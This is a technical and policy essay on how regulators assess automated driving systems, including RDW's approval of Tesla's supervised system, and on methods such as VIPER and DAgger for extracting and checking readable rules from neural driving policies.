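A guidance and interpretation document explains how to apply the two regulations and what evidence to supply. It presents the regulatory text alongside explanations and examples (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). The latest version is dated 13 November 2026, and WP.29 could adopt the document in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

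The published summaries of the guidance list system descriptions and the structure of the safety case among its topics, but not explanations of individual decisions or human-readable rules. A manufacturer would most naturally put extracted rules in the system description or cite them in the safety case. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have the guidance state that its examples are not compulsory and that authorities should assess each safety case on its own merits. Under that proposal, a manufacturer could offer rules, but an authority could discount them.

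AI came up during the drafting. In December 2025, the trade associations for parts suppliers and car makers submitted a paper titled *ADS: Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). Two governments have since proposed quite different approaches, both summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested regulating AI through an "AI management system" covering the manufacturer's procedures for data, model development, validation and change control. This would avoid both AI-specific product tests and re-approval of model updates. Under this proposal, an authority would have little reason to look at a policy's rules. Japan's paper from the same month lists problems with end-to-end systems: limited visibility into their decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding root causes after an accident. It leaves open whether such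 systems need their own requirements.

Japan's approach gives extracted rules the better opening, but for the systems in which they are hardest to obtain.

The working group expects at least two rounds of amendments to the regulations in its next phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs. British officials have already found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. They have also looked at approving an ADS separately from the car, and list withheld information as a possible problem. If a supplier keeps its network secret, the car maker may also have to rely on the supplier's account of the rules that explain it.

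### The EU, the UK, the US and China

Under the EU's amended Regulation 2022/1426, approval authorities mainly examine what the system does in particular traffic situations. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the assessment relies heavily on scenarios relevant to each use. The recitals also call for criteria to judge whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses those scenarios and their hazards, and for in-use data that manufacturers must report. In spot checks, the authority examines whether the safety argument is understandable and logical. Extracted rules might make an argument easier to understand, but a manufacturer can meet that requirement without describing how the network reaches a decision.

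In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, calls the new UN regulation technology-neutral and performance-based, and expects it to help bring automated vehicles to British roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the British government proposed that the UN guidance should have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the "competent and careful" standard. They could use a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach. A manufacturer that wrote down what a careful driver does could compare that description with the extracted rules and would immediately see that the minimum gap is missing.

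A manufacturer in the United States does not need to show the federal regulator how an automated vehicle makes decisions before selling it. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects incident reports instead, and NHTSA (2026) sought to extend that programme for three years with lighter requirements. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on the safety case and behavioural competencies, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in the 1998 agreement start a process to adopt a global technical regulation, but can decline by giving written reasons. *Comments on Proposed UN Global Technical Regulation for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, supports the draft's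 performance-based approach over prescriptive requirements.

China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Chinese authorities will therefore probably want the same main kinds of evidence: an account of safety management, a safety case, test results and monitoring. The session report does not describe the additional provisions, so it is unclear whether any of them concerns decision logic.

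### Testing behaviour or inspecting mechanisms

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU approves automated vehicles without first resolving the uncertainty about how they will behave on the road, which regulators cannot fully inspect or verify in a laboratory. Eriksson finds that the 2022 regulation limits driving to an ODD, uses scenarios to test the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its components, and moves much of the checking onto public roads and into the period after sale. On this account, testing is no longer separate from deployment, and the public become subjects in a growing experiment.

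Eriksson builds on the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three forms of algorithmic opacity. An algorithm can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because the people affected lack the technical training to read it, or because it is a learned model too large and complex for anyone to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth form, the opacity of behaviour that emerges when a vehicle interacts with an open, physical environment.

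Extracted rules make a policy readable for someone without training in machine learning, and they replace a huge model with a small one, though this may introduce errors. They don't reduce secrecy if the manufacturer keeps them in a confidential file. They also describe only the automated car's behavior, not how other drivers respond to it. If the car's cautious braking tempts drivers behind it to overtake and cut in, each of its decisions might match a sensible rule even though the interaction is dangerous. Finding that danger takes a closed-loop test or experience on the road.

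Authorities have good reason to prefer tests of behaviour, because they examine the car itself, whereas an explanation may be wrong. A test with a stationary vehicle halfway into the lane can reveal the failure that rule 1 obscures. A performance-based law also leaves manufacturers free to change their technology.

The case for explanations is strongest in situations that tests don't cover. Balcombe's 2023 UN symposium talk, *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, linked predictability and explainability to both authorising intended behaviour and monitoring actual behaviour. It used the case of Molly, a girl hit while crossing a road alone. After a collision like that, investigators need to know what the vehicle detected and why it acted as it did, which they can't learn from a good average safety record. Japan's concern about root causes is similar.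 In 2022, France more broadly called transparency the basis for trust in AI and stressed the need to check that such systems work properly (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

None of this shows that authorities should demand extracted rules in particular. In Molly's case, a recording of what the car perceived and did would be more useful than a general rule, because the collision may be a situation where the rule doesn't match the policy's behavior. Before approval, rules are useful mainly as a source of ideas for tests. If a law required every manufacturer to submit rules but not evidence of their accuracy, authorities could end up with more paperwork and unwarranted confidence. It seems easier to defend a more modest requirement that manufacturers who rely on rules show how well those rules predict the policy, and let the authority choose some of the situations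 used for the comparison.

### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

On 10 April 2026, in a closely watched decision, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly sold in Europe as Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised. Neural networks choose the car's manoeuvres, but a driver must supervise. The system counts as driver assistance, so neither Regulation No. 185 nor the EU's ADS regulation governs it. The approval used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, an exemption for new technology that does not fit existing rules.

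That approval applies only in the Netherlands. EU-wide use requires a majority vote in a committee of member states, according to RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*. Meanwhile, other countries can recognise the Dutch approval for their own roads, and several have.

#### The evidence RDW disclosed

After a parliamentary debate in June, RDW, the approval authority, described its work in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had assessed Tesla's system for more than 18 months, with over 1,000 test runs of its own and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. The assessment also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. One analysis compared test vehicles with the system to recent Teslas without it. RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis and checked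 whether the data were complete, verifiable and accurate.

RDW's explanation describes only evidence about behaviour. It does not mention extracted rules or any other account of how the networks choose an action. It also gives no results for the comparison, so outsiders can't judge whether the two groups of cars had similar roads and drivers. RDW says it can't always provide details because of commercially sensitive information.

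RDW has raised the frequency of Tesla's mandatory reports from yearly to monthly. By the time of the explanation, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". If none went unreported, the same calculation as for event-free hours puts the rate, with 95% confidence, below

3 / 24,000,000 km = 1 per 8 million km.

The figure is useful evidence about fairly common problems but provides very little evidence about fatal crashes, which are far rarer than such problems in ordinary traffic. It also measures the car together with a driver who was supposed to correct its mistakes, so an approval authority could not apply it to a version with nobody supervising.

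Eriksson wrote about a different regulation, but the pattern is similar, with extensive tests of overall behaviour followed by closer monitoring of cars customers already drive.

#### Critics and concessions

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, disputes RDW's statement that correct use of the system improves road safety, arguing in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supports it. The letter also cites two American investigations of the US version, one into cars running red lights.

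Extracted rules can omit the kind of exception at issue in the red-light investigation. Any reasonable set of rules for this policy would probably include "If the light is red, stop", because the car nearly always does.

ETSC cites a Reuters report of 15 June that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. RDW responds that it does not rely solely on the manufacturer's information and that it verified Tesla's data through its own tests. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the underlying figures.

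ETSC also objects to the procedure. The committee meets behind closed doors, and a vote in favour would oblige the Commission to propose changes to the UN regulation on driver assistance, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. A decision about one company's product would therefore shape the rules for everyone. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) notes that Europe also has no counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently.

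Tesla has made concessions while pressing for approval. It changed the system's name after regulators objected. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported on 3 November that RDW had approved Tesla's request to cut how far the software may exceed the speed limit in Europe, from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 100 km/h, that lowers the maximum from 150 to 110 km/h. Sweden had earlier indicated it might oppose the system because of how it handles speed limits.

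The speed margin is the closest thing to a readable driving rule in the public record of this approval. Officials could object to it without knowing anything about neural networks, and Tesla could change it. The dispute over it suggests that regulators will engage with a clear rule when they have one. But people set this limit rather than inferring it from the networks' behaviour, so the dispute is not evidence that regulators could rely on a rule that an engineer had fitted to the policy.

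#### Status in early December 2026

The committee discussed the application at two earlier meetings without voting. The draft agenda for 15 December is the first to include a vote (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supportive countries to 12 of 27, three short of the number Tesla needs (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). Germany's transport minister has backed rapid EU-wide approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*).

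The European Commission still wants safety-related changes before it grants EU-wide approval to Tesla's assisted driving system, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026). But Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expects approval in December, according to *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (EconoTimes, 2026).

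## Extracting rules from a driving policy

People chose Tesla's speed margin, but when a network has learned a behaviour, an engineer infers the rules from what the car does. The engineer picks a set of predicates, collects situations, and runs the policy on each one to see which action it chooses. The engineer then fits a short set of rules to the results, prunes rules that explain little, and repeats the process with new situations. A mistake at any step can produce a readable list of rules that misdescribes the car's behaviour.

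### Choosing the predicates

Software that fits rules to a driving policy can use only the conditions the engineer gives it. A decision tree usually compares one quantity with a constant at each node, so some simple conditions take many tests to express. Suppose the inputs are the car's position and an obstacle's position, both in whole metres along the road. To express "the obstacle is less than 5 metres ahead", the tree needs a separate test for each position of the car. If the car is at 10 metres, the tree tests whether the obstacle is before 15; if the car is at 11, it tests whether the obstacle is before 16; and so on. A 100-metre stretch takes about a hundred tests. If the engineer adds the distance between the two as an input, the tree needs only one. Rieder and colleagues, whose trees explain which actions a shield allows, let users add distances like this by hand and leave automatic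 generation of predicates to future work.

A missing predicate does more harm than a clumsy one. Suppose the network in the four-rule car does react to traffic from behind, but the engineer has defined "free" as "no vehicle alongside". The data contain 110 situations in which the time to collision is between 2 and 4 seconds and the next lane counts as free. The network changes lane in 95 of them and brakes gently in the other 15, where a fast car is approaching from behind. No available predicate separates the two groups, so the tree assigns the majority action to all 110 situations, and rule 2 is unchanged. A reviewer might then object that the car ignores traffic from behind when it changes lane, even though the network does react to it.

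If the network ignores traffic from behind, it changes lane in all 110 situations, but the printed rule is the same. Engineers should therefore print the count next to each rule. A count of 95 out of 110 is a sign that the network is using something the rule leaves out. A count of 110 out of 110 is more reassuring, but only if some of those situations had a fast car behind.

### Why recorded drives are not enough

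The obvious way to collect situations is to record everything while the network drives, but this record leaves out the situations that the network avoids. A tree fitted to the record will occasionally make mistakes, and each mistake can take the car into one of these missing situations, where the tree's next choice is close to a guess.

If the tree errs with probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers from its first error, it spends about εT²/2 steps off course on average when εT is small. Doubling the length of the drive therefore quadruples that number. With one error per 1,000 decisions and a drive of 200 steps, the tree spends about 20 steps off course, compared with 0.2 if it recovered immediately.

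The usual remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an older method. The tree drives, and the engineer runs the network on every situation the tree encounters and adds the network's choices to the tree's training data. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on four simulated driving tasks. The scores are average rewards, so higher is better.

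| Task | Network | Tree from the network's drives | Tree from DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a curving lane | 478 | −359 (256 leaves) | 395 (16 leaves) |
| Smoothing traffic on a one-lane ring | 122 | 123 (32 leaves) | 122 (16 leaves) |
| Smoothing traffic on a multi-lane ring | 1,012 | 503 (256 leaves) | 1,249 (31 leaves) |
| Smoothing traffic on a figure-of-eight | 1,104 | 831 (256 leaves) | 1,114 (16 leaves) |

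Copying recorded drives worked on the one-lane ring, perhaps because a car that only follows others around a loop meets few kinds of situations. On the other tasks, it produced trees that were much larger and performed much worse.

The multi-lane ring results also show that reward is a poor test of how accurately a tree describes a network. The DAgger tree scored 23% more than the network it was supposed to copy, so it must have driven differently. It may drive better, but its higher score is not a reason to trust it as a description of what the network does.

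### VIPER

DAgger counts every disagreement with the network equally, although choosing the wrong action matters far more in some situations than in others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a measure of cost. Their algorithm, VIPER, runs as follows:

1. The network drives, and the software records each situation with the network's action.
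2. The software fits a decision tree to a sample of the data, drawing costly situations more often.
3. The new tree drives. For every situation it reaches, the software records what the network would have done there.
4. The software adds these examples to all the earlier ones and returns to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, the software keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

The loss from each action the tree picks can be calculated from the Q-function, which many reinforcement learning methods compute anyway. Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected if the car takes action a in situation s and the network makes every later decision. V(s) is the same quantity when the network also chooses the action in s. If the tree picks action a, the loss is V(s) − Q(s, a). Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these losses over a drive by the tree equals, on average, the total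 reward lost by letting the tree drive instead of the network.

Nobody knows which action the tree will pick before fitting it, so VIPER uses the worst one. It samples each situation in proportion to

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Where every action is about equally good, the weight is close to zero. Where one wrong action causes a crash, it is large.

Bastani and colleagues also construct a small example in which counting how often each policy agrees with the best one ranks two policies in the wrong order. The best policy moves left along a row of positions and turns down at one of them to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left matches it everywhere except at that position, but collects no reward. A policy that always goes right disagrees with it almost everywhere, but collects a reward nearly as large. Comparing the two by value lost correctly ranks the second policy higher.

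This scheme has two weak points. First, the proof that the tree's total loss stays in proportion to the length of the task requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic based on a proven method. Second, the weights depend on the reward that the developer chose. If that reward has no penalty for tailgating, the Q-values of all the actions may be similar when the car is too close to a van. VIPER will then rarely sample that situation, and the rules may well omit whatever the network does there. Some training methods produce no Q-function at all. For those, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action, so the weights reflect the network's confidence instead of how serious a mistake would be.

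#### One round on the four-rule car

This example uses the four-rule car with invented numbers. The engineer records 1,000 situations while the network drives. The time to collision is under 2 seconds in only 2 of them, because the network usually acts earlier. To keep the tree short, the engineer prunes any split that corrects fewer than 2% of the examples. A split at 2 seconds would correct only 0.2%, so the engineer prunes it. The example omits the weights for now to keep the effect of the tree's own drives separate. The first tree has three rules: keep speed if the time to collision is at least 4 seconds; otherwise change lane if the next lane is free; otherwise brake gently. It agrees with the network in 99.8% of the recorded situations.

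The three-rule tree then drives in simulation. When another car cuts in sharply and the next lane is occupied, the tree brakes gently, and the gap keeps shrinking. Its 1,000 situations include 28 with a time to collision under 2 seconds, and in all of them the network would have braked hard. The combined data now have 30 such situations out of 2,000. That is 1.5%, so the pruning rule would still remove the split. With the weights, the picture changes:

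| Situation | Number | V(s) | Value of worst action | Weight | Share of data | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds or more | 1,800 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 90% | 28% |
| 2 to 4 seconds, next lane free | 110 | 98 | 78 | 20 | 5.5% | 17% |
| 2 to 4 seconds, next lane occupied | 60 | 95 | 15 | 80 | 3% | 37% |
| Under 2 seconds | 30 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 1.5% | 18% |

The split at 2 seconds now corrects 18% of the weighted sample, so it stays in the tree. The new tree has all four rules, and the engineer uses it as the driving policy in the next round.

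#### How large the trees get

Bastani and colleagues didn't test VIPER on driving, but on the video game Pong, with 80 rounds of ten games each, it produced a tree of 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. A binary tree of 769 nodes has 385 leaves, each of which is a rule, so the description is still long. A tree of 127 nodes, or 64 rules, was enough for a score of 20. On this evidence, giving up the last few per cent of performance can make the rules much easier to read.

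Better algorithms can help a little. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance. But some networks don't resemble any tree of reasonable size, and trees extracted from them perform poorly (*Iterative Bounding MDPs*, 2021).

### Logic programs, temporal formulas and graphs

Decision trees are a sensible default because they are quick to fit, find thresholds such as "4 seconds" in the data, and give exactly one action in every situation. Other forms of rules can express things that trees can't.

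**Inductive logic programming** searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples of a concept and none of the negative ones. The rules can contain variables, so a single rule such as "changing lane is dangerous if any vehicle behind in that lane is faster" applies to any number of vehicles. A decision tree, by contrast, needs separate inputs for each vehicle.

Sharifi and Fallah (2023), in *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, used this method for motorway driving, although their published rules contain no variables. They divide the area around the car into eight sectors, each either empty or occupied by a vehicle that is slower, faster or about as fast. The software found ten rules, each from roughly 1,000 labelled situations and in under five seconds. One rule states that moving right is dangerous if there is a faster vehicle behind on that side or a slower one ahead. This rule includes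 the check on rear traffic that rule 2 lacks.

Another of the ten rules favours the left lane when a vehicle is ahead and the left and front-left sectors are empty. On its own, this rule has the same gap as rule 2. The car avoids the hazard because other code removes dangerous moves first, so a reviewer needs to see that code too.

In 100 simulated runs based on recorded German motorway traffic, the car with these rules had no collisions, while a neural network trained to copy human lane changes had 14. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, which had trained on traffic in only one direction, while half the runs went the other way. Even with no collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate for the rules could still be as high as about 3%.

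More importantly for a reviewer, Sharifi and Fallah labelled the examples themselves, from their knowledge of driving, so their rules record human judgement rather than a network's behaviour. An engineer could use a network's choices as labels instead, but Sharifi and Fallah acknowledge that the software copes badly with mislabelled examples, and the 95 lane changes and 15 braking manoeuvres above would look like mislabelled examples. The method also can't find numerical thresholds, so someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a safe distance.

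**Temporal-logic inference** works on whole drives instead of single situations. In the simplest version, an engineer writes a formula with an unknown value τ, such as "whenever the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, the car brakes within τ seconds". Software then finds the smallest τ for which the formula holds in every recorded drive. If the car took 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.1 seconds to brake in five drives, τ is 1.1. The engineer would want to look at the fifth drive. An ordinary decision tree could easily have hidden it, because each test in the tree concerns a single moment. More advanced versions also search for the formula itself. Both kinds are better for answering a specific question about timing than for describing the policy in general.

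**A policy graph** is a map of the situations that the policy reached. Each node is a combination of predicate values, and each arrow shows an action, the node it led to and how often this happened. For the four-rule car, the node "2 to 4 seconds, next lane free" might have one arrow showing that the car changed lane 95 times and another showing that it braked gently 15 times. If there is a predicate for a wrong-way driver but the data contain none, the graph has no node for that situation, so a reviewer can see the gap in the data, whereas a tree would still assign the situation an action.

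The drawback of a graph is its size. Sharifi and Fallah's eight sectors, with four possibilities for each, give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, and even the fraction that occurs in practice may be too much to read. A reader who follows several arrows in a row may also infer a sequence of events that never happened in any single drive. For a first reading, a short tree with the counts from a graph printed next to its rules is probably best.

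### Trees that drive the car

Paleja and colleagues mainly wanted a tree that learns to drive without copying a network. Training by small adjustments doesn't work well with yes-or-no tests, so earlier researchers trained trees with soft tests, which combine all the inputs into a probability of going left or right. After training, they replaced each soft test with a yes-or-no test that compares only the most important input with a threshold. This conversion could ruin the policy. In the lane-keeping task, it lowered one tree's score from 465 to −43,526.

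Paleja and colleagues simplify the tree at every step of training, so people later read the same tree that was trained. Its leaves contain short formulas, such as one that computes a steering angle from two inputs. In lane keeping, a tree with 16 leaves and two inputs per leaf scored 459, close to the large network's 478.

The paper's headline figure is an advantage of up to 33% over neural networks, which matches a comparison between the best tree on the multi-lane ring and the average of three networks. Compared with the best of those networks, the advantage is about 3%. The trees are short, but their inputs in the ring tasks are the positions and speeds of all the vehicles, so a safety reviewer can easily read a test on the position of vehicle 7 but learns very little from it.

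A follow-up paper, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), covers more realistic roads. In one task, the car joins a simulated section of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, crosses four-lane traffic and leaves by a later exit. The results cover ten runs for each controller.

| Controller | Parameters | Average reward | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
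| Tree, 2 leaves, 1 input per leaf | 15 | 879 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 inputs per leaf | 23 | 900 | 7 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 input per leaf | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 inputs per leaf | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 input per leaf | 69 | 872 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

The best tree matched the medium network on safety with far fewer parameters. Anyone could read all five trees in a few minutes, but four of them attempted unsafe lane changes. The worst tree earned only 6% less reward than the best, so neither a short tree nor a good score was a sign of safe driving. The large network caused one collision, and the trees caused none. Because the simulator prevents actual crashes, the researchers defined a collision as braking harder than 10 m/s².

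In a test in the same paper, 34 readers received a tree, a written version of a tree or a diagram of a neural network, and had to work out the model's output from a set of inputs. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and faster with both the tree and the text. They did about equally well with the tree and the text, so a developer can probably choose whichever form reviewers prefer. Adding a picture of the traffic didn't help. However, the task was arithmetic done by hand, which makes the neural network a very weak baseline, and readers didn't have to judge whether a rule was dangerous.

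In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) at the German Fraunhofer institutes trained a network to keep safety distances, then replaced it with a tree extracted by a procedure modified for safety. They report that the tree is safer than the network, and they prove that it avoids all catastrophic events in a linearized model of the driving, which approximates the motion with straight-line equations. Fraunhofer SCS's *AI framework for autonomous systems* describes what appears to be the same method, under the name SafeVIPER, applied to overtaking several vehicles, for example on a motorway, and finding the best moment to change lane.

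These claims come from the developers, and the proof depends on how accurate the linearized model is. If the claims hold, they are a good argument for using the tree to drive instead of the network. But a tree that is safer than the network must behave differently from it in some situations, which makes the tree an unreliable description of the network.

### Deploying the tree or describing the network

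When the tree itself controls the car, reviewers can read the policy that acts on the road, and software can check it quickly. Each leaf covers a simple region of the inputs, so a program can go through the leaves and find the smallest input change that would alter the action. In the four-rule car, with a time to collision of 2.3 seconds and the next lane free, an error of just over 0.3 seconds in the time to collision turns a lane change into hard braking. Bastani and colleagues' program took under 3 seconds per situation to run this check on their 769-node Pong tree. For a neural network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four situations and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The check measures how sensitive a decision is to changes in the inputs, but proving that a whole drive stays safe also requires a model of the traffic.

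Extraction can introduce new faults. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. Verification then showed that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network handled that case correctly. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one node at the top, and proved that the repaired version never loses. If the tree had only described the network, the fault would have been a false alarm and the repair would not have affected play.

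Deploying a tree in place of the network lowers performance, by an amount that varies a lot by task. In lane keeping, the DAgger tree scored 17% lower than the network. On a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues' tree scored only 4% lower, but it had 9,757 nodes. A deployed tree can also respond only to what its predicates describe. If a network has learned to slow down when a pedestrian looks about to step off the kerb, a tree with no predicate for this will lose the behaviour.

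A developer who keeps the network and only describes it avoids these losses, but has to show that the description is accurate, both at first and after each retraining. Deploying the tree seems better for tactical decisions with a few well-measured inputs, such as lane changes on a motorway. The case for keeping the network is stronger in city traffic, where many of the factors that matter have no agreed name.

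#### Explaining a shield

A shield is a compromise in which the network still chooses the action, but only from those the shield permits. Rieder and colleagues tested their explanations of shields on a simulated motorway, where the shield had to keep the car at least 20 metres from other vehicles. With two lanes and a variable speed, the shield was a table of 3,553 entries, and a single tree for the whole table had 113 nodes. Splitting the explanation gave an upper tree of 9 nodes, which sorts situations by risk, and lower trees of 33 nodes on average, which list the permitted actions. With three lanes, the table grew to 232,216 entries, the single tree to 555 nodes and the upper tree to 57.

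An operator asking about one moment needs to read only the upper tree and one lower tree, but an assessor judging the entire shield needs to read the lower tree for every branch that leads to a risky situation. The experiments measure explainability only by tree size, and the researchers list a user study as future work.

The upper tree classifies every state in the shield's model correctly, since the software can list all the states. This is an advantage over rules fitted to a sample of a network's behaviour, but the tree can still be large. In *SOS* (2019), a similar conversion turned a computed car-following strategy with almost 6 million entries into a tree of about 2,713 nodes. Allowing the car to follow at a greater distance cut the tree to 1,247 nodes, which is still more than 600 rules.

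### Camera-to-control models

A decision tree fitted directly to camera images would test whether particular pixels are brighter than some value, and reviewers could not use those tests. Before writing rules for an end-to-end network, the engineer therefore needs to add a layer that turns images into named concepts.

In VIPER's Pong experiment, the network played from screen images, while the decision tree used seven numbers extracted from the same images, such as the position and speed of the ball. Those numbers describe a game of Pong quite well, but describing a street takes far more, and an engineer can't be sure that the list is complete.

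The concepts in the rules can come from a separate perception model or from small classifiers trained on the driving network's internal signals. A developer can also build the network so that every decision passes through named concepts. This ties the rules more closely to the policy but restricts what the network can learn.

A separate perception model adds its own errors to the rules. Suppose it misses a motorcycle that the driving network has detected. The data then show the network braking gently next to an apparently free lane, and the engineer may conclude that the policy is inconsistent. If the perception model detects the motorcycle and the driving network doesn't, the data show a lane change into an occupied lane, which is a real hazard. Someone has to check the images to tell a perception error from a policy error.

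Vision-language-action models, which take images and text and produce both driving commands and text, have the same problem. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept layer for one such model. A second vision-language model, whose weights stay fixed during training, labels each image with a list of true-or-false predicates, such as whether the road is wet. Dagda and colleagues use these predicates to check the driving model against rules that people wrote, not to extract rules from it.

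The driving model also writes out its reasoning, but this text does not remove the need to extract rules. The model learns to write it by imitating reference explanations, while a separate output produces the throttle and steering values. Nothing in the design forces the two to agree, so a reviewer should treat the text as another claim to test.

Rule extraction has worked on simulated driving tasks with at most a few dozen named inputs. The work by Dagda and colleagues therefore doesn't fill the gap that Atakishiyev and colleagues found for end-to-end networks, and a manufacturer who offers extracted rules for a camera-to-control system is going well beyond the evidence.

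### Rules written in advance

People can also write rules for the car based on the law. Dagda and colleagues translated parts of the UK Highway Code into logical rules on speed, following distance and priority for vulnerable road users. During training, the software predicts where each possible action would take the car over a short period. It scores the action +1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each one it breaks, then averages these scores and adds a small bonus for compliance. A further term penalises actions that differ from an expert driver's. On recorded data from the CARLA simulator, the best version passed 97.6% of the checks, up from 92.9% before this training.

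The result comes from recorded situations, so it doesn't show how the model would drive over a whole journey. The checks also depend on the second vision-language model. If it misses a pedestrian at a crossing, the software doesn't apply the priority rule and records no violation, whatever the car does.

Turning law into code requires decisions that the law leaves open. For following distance, Dagda and colleagues multiply a basic stopping distance by the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle type. If a wet road had a factor of 2 and fog a factor of 1.5, fog would not increase the required distance on a wet road. A safety engineer might object to that, and because the choice is written down, the engineer can challenge the people who made it.

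Written rules are most useful to a reviewer alongside extracted ones. A program that compares the two can flag the tailgating that rule 4 allows, so a reader doesn't have to notice it. The program can check only the written rules that someone has encoded, and confirming that the car behaves as rule 4 predicts still requires running the actual policy.

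## Measuring whether the rules match the policy

Fidelity, the share of situations in which the rules and the policy agree, has a simple formula. If D is a set of n situations, π(s) is the network's action in situation s and π̂(s) is the action the rules give, then

fidelity(D) = (number of situations s in D where π̂(s) = π(s)) / n.

The score depends on D as much as on the rules. In the worked example for the four-rule car, the time to collision is at least 4 seconds in 1,800 of the 2,000 situations, and the network keeps its speed in all 1,800. The single rule "always keep speed" would therefore score 90%, and a fidelity of 92% is only 2 percentage points above that baseline.

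The engineer also has to decide what counts as the same action. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, fitted a tree to a network that chooses among 219 switching actions in a simulated electricity grid. The tree picked the network's highest-ranked action in 78.3% of test situations and one of its top three in 99.9%. A top-three match is informative when there are 219 actions, but the four-rule car has only four, so its rules would fail the same test only when they picked the network's lowest-ranked action.

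The rules' steering angles and braking forces almost never match the network's exactly, so engineers measure the size of the error. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, use the mean squared error. This average can hide a rare but dangerous error. For example, if the rules misjudge the network's braking by 0.1 m/s² in 999 situations and by 6 m/s² in one, the root mean squared error is only about 0.2 m/s².

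### Four measures of agreement

The three-rule tree from the VIPER example brakes gently when the time to collision is under 2 seconds, while the network brakes hard. If the tree and the network agree everywhere else, the tree gets four very different scores.

| Measure | Situations compared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on recorded states | 1,000 from the network's drives, 2 of them under 2 seconds | 99.8% |
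| Agreement in closed-loop driving | 1,000 from the tree's own drives, 28 of them under 2 seconds | 97.2% |
| Agreement weighted by consequence | All 2,000, with VIPER's weights | 81.5% |
| Agreement inside a hazardous region | The 30 under 2 seconds | 0% |

Agreement on recorded states is easiest to measure because it needs no simulator. It shows how well the rules match the policy in ordinary traffic. A closed-loop test also covers the situations that a driver's own errors lead to, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) explains.

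Such errors are likely even when the rules match the network on nearly every decision. If they disagreed at random on 1% of decisions, a drive of 200 decisions would have an 87% chance of containing at least one disagreement. An engineer can check the effect of these disagreements by starting the network and the rules in the same situation, letting each drive, and comparing the smallest gap and the hardest braking. This check matters most if the rules will drive the car. If they only describe the network, agreement in the situations the network itself reaches matters more.

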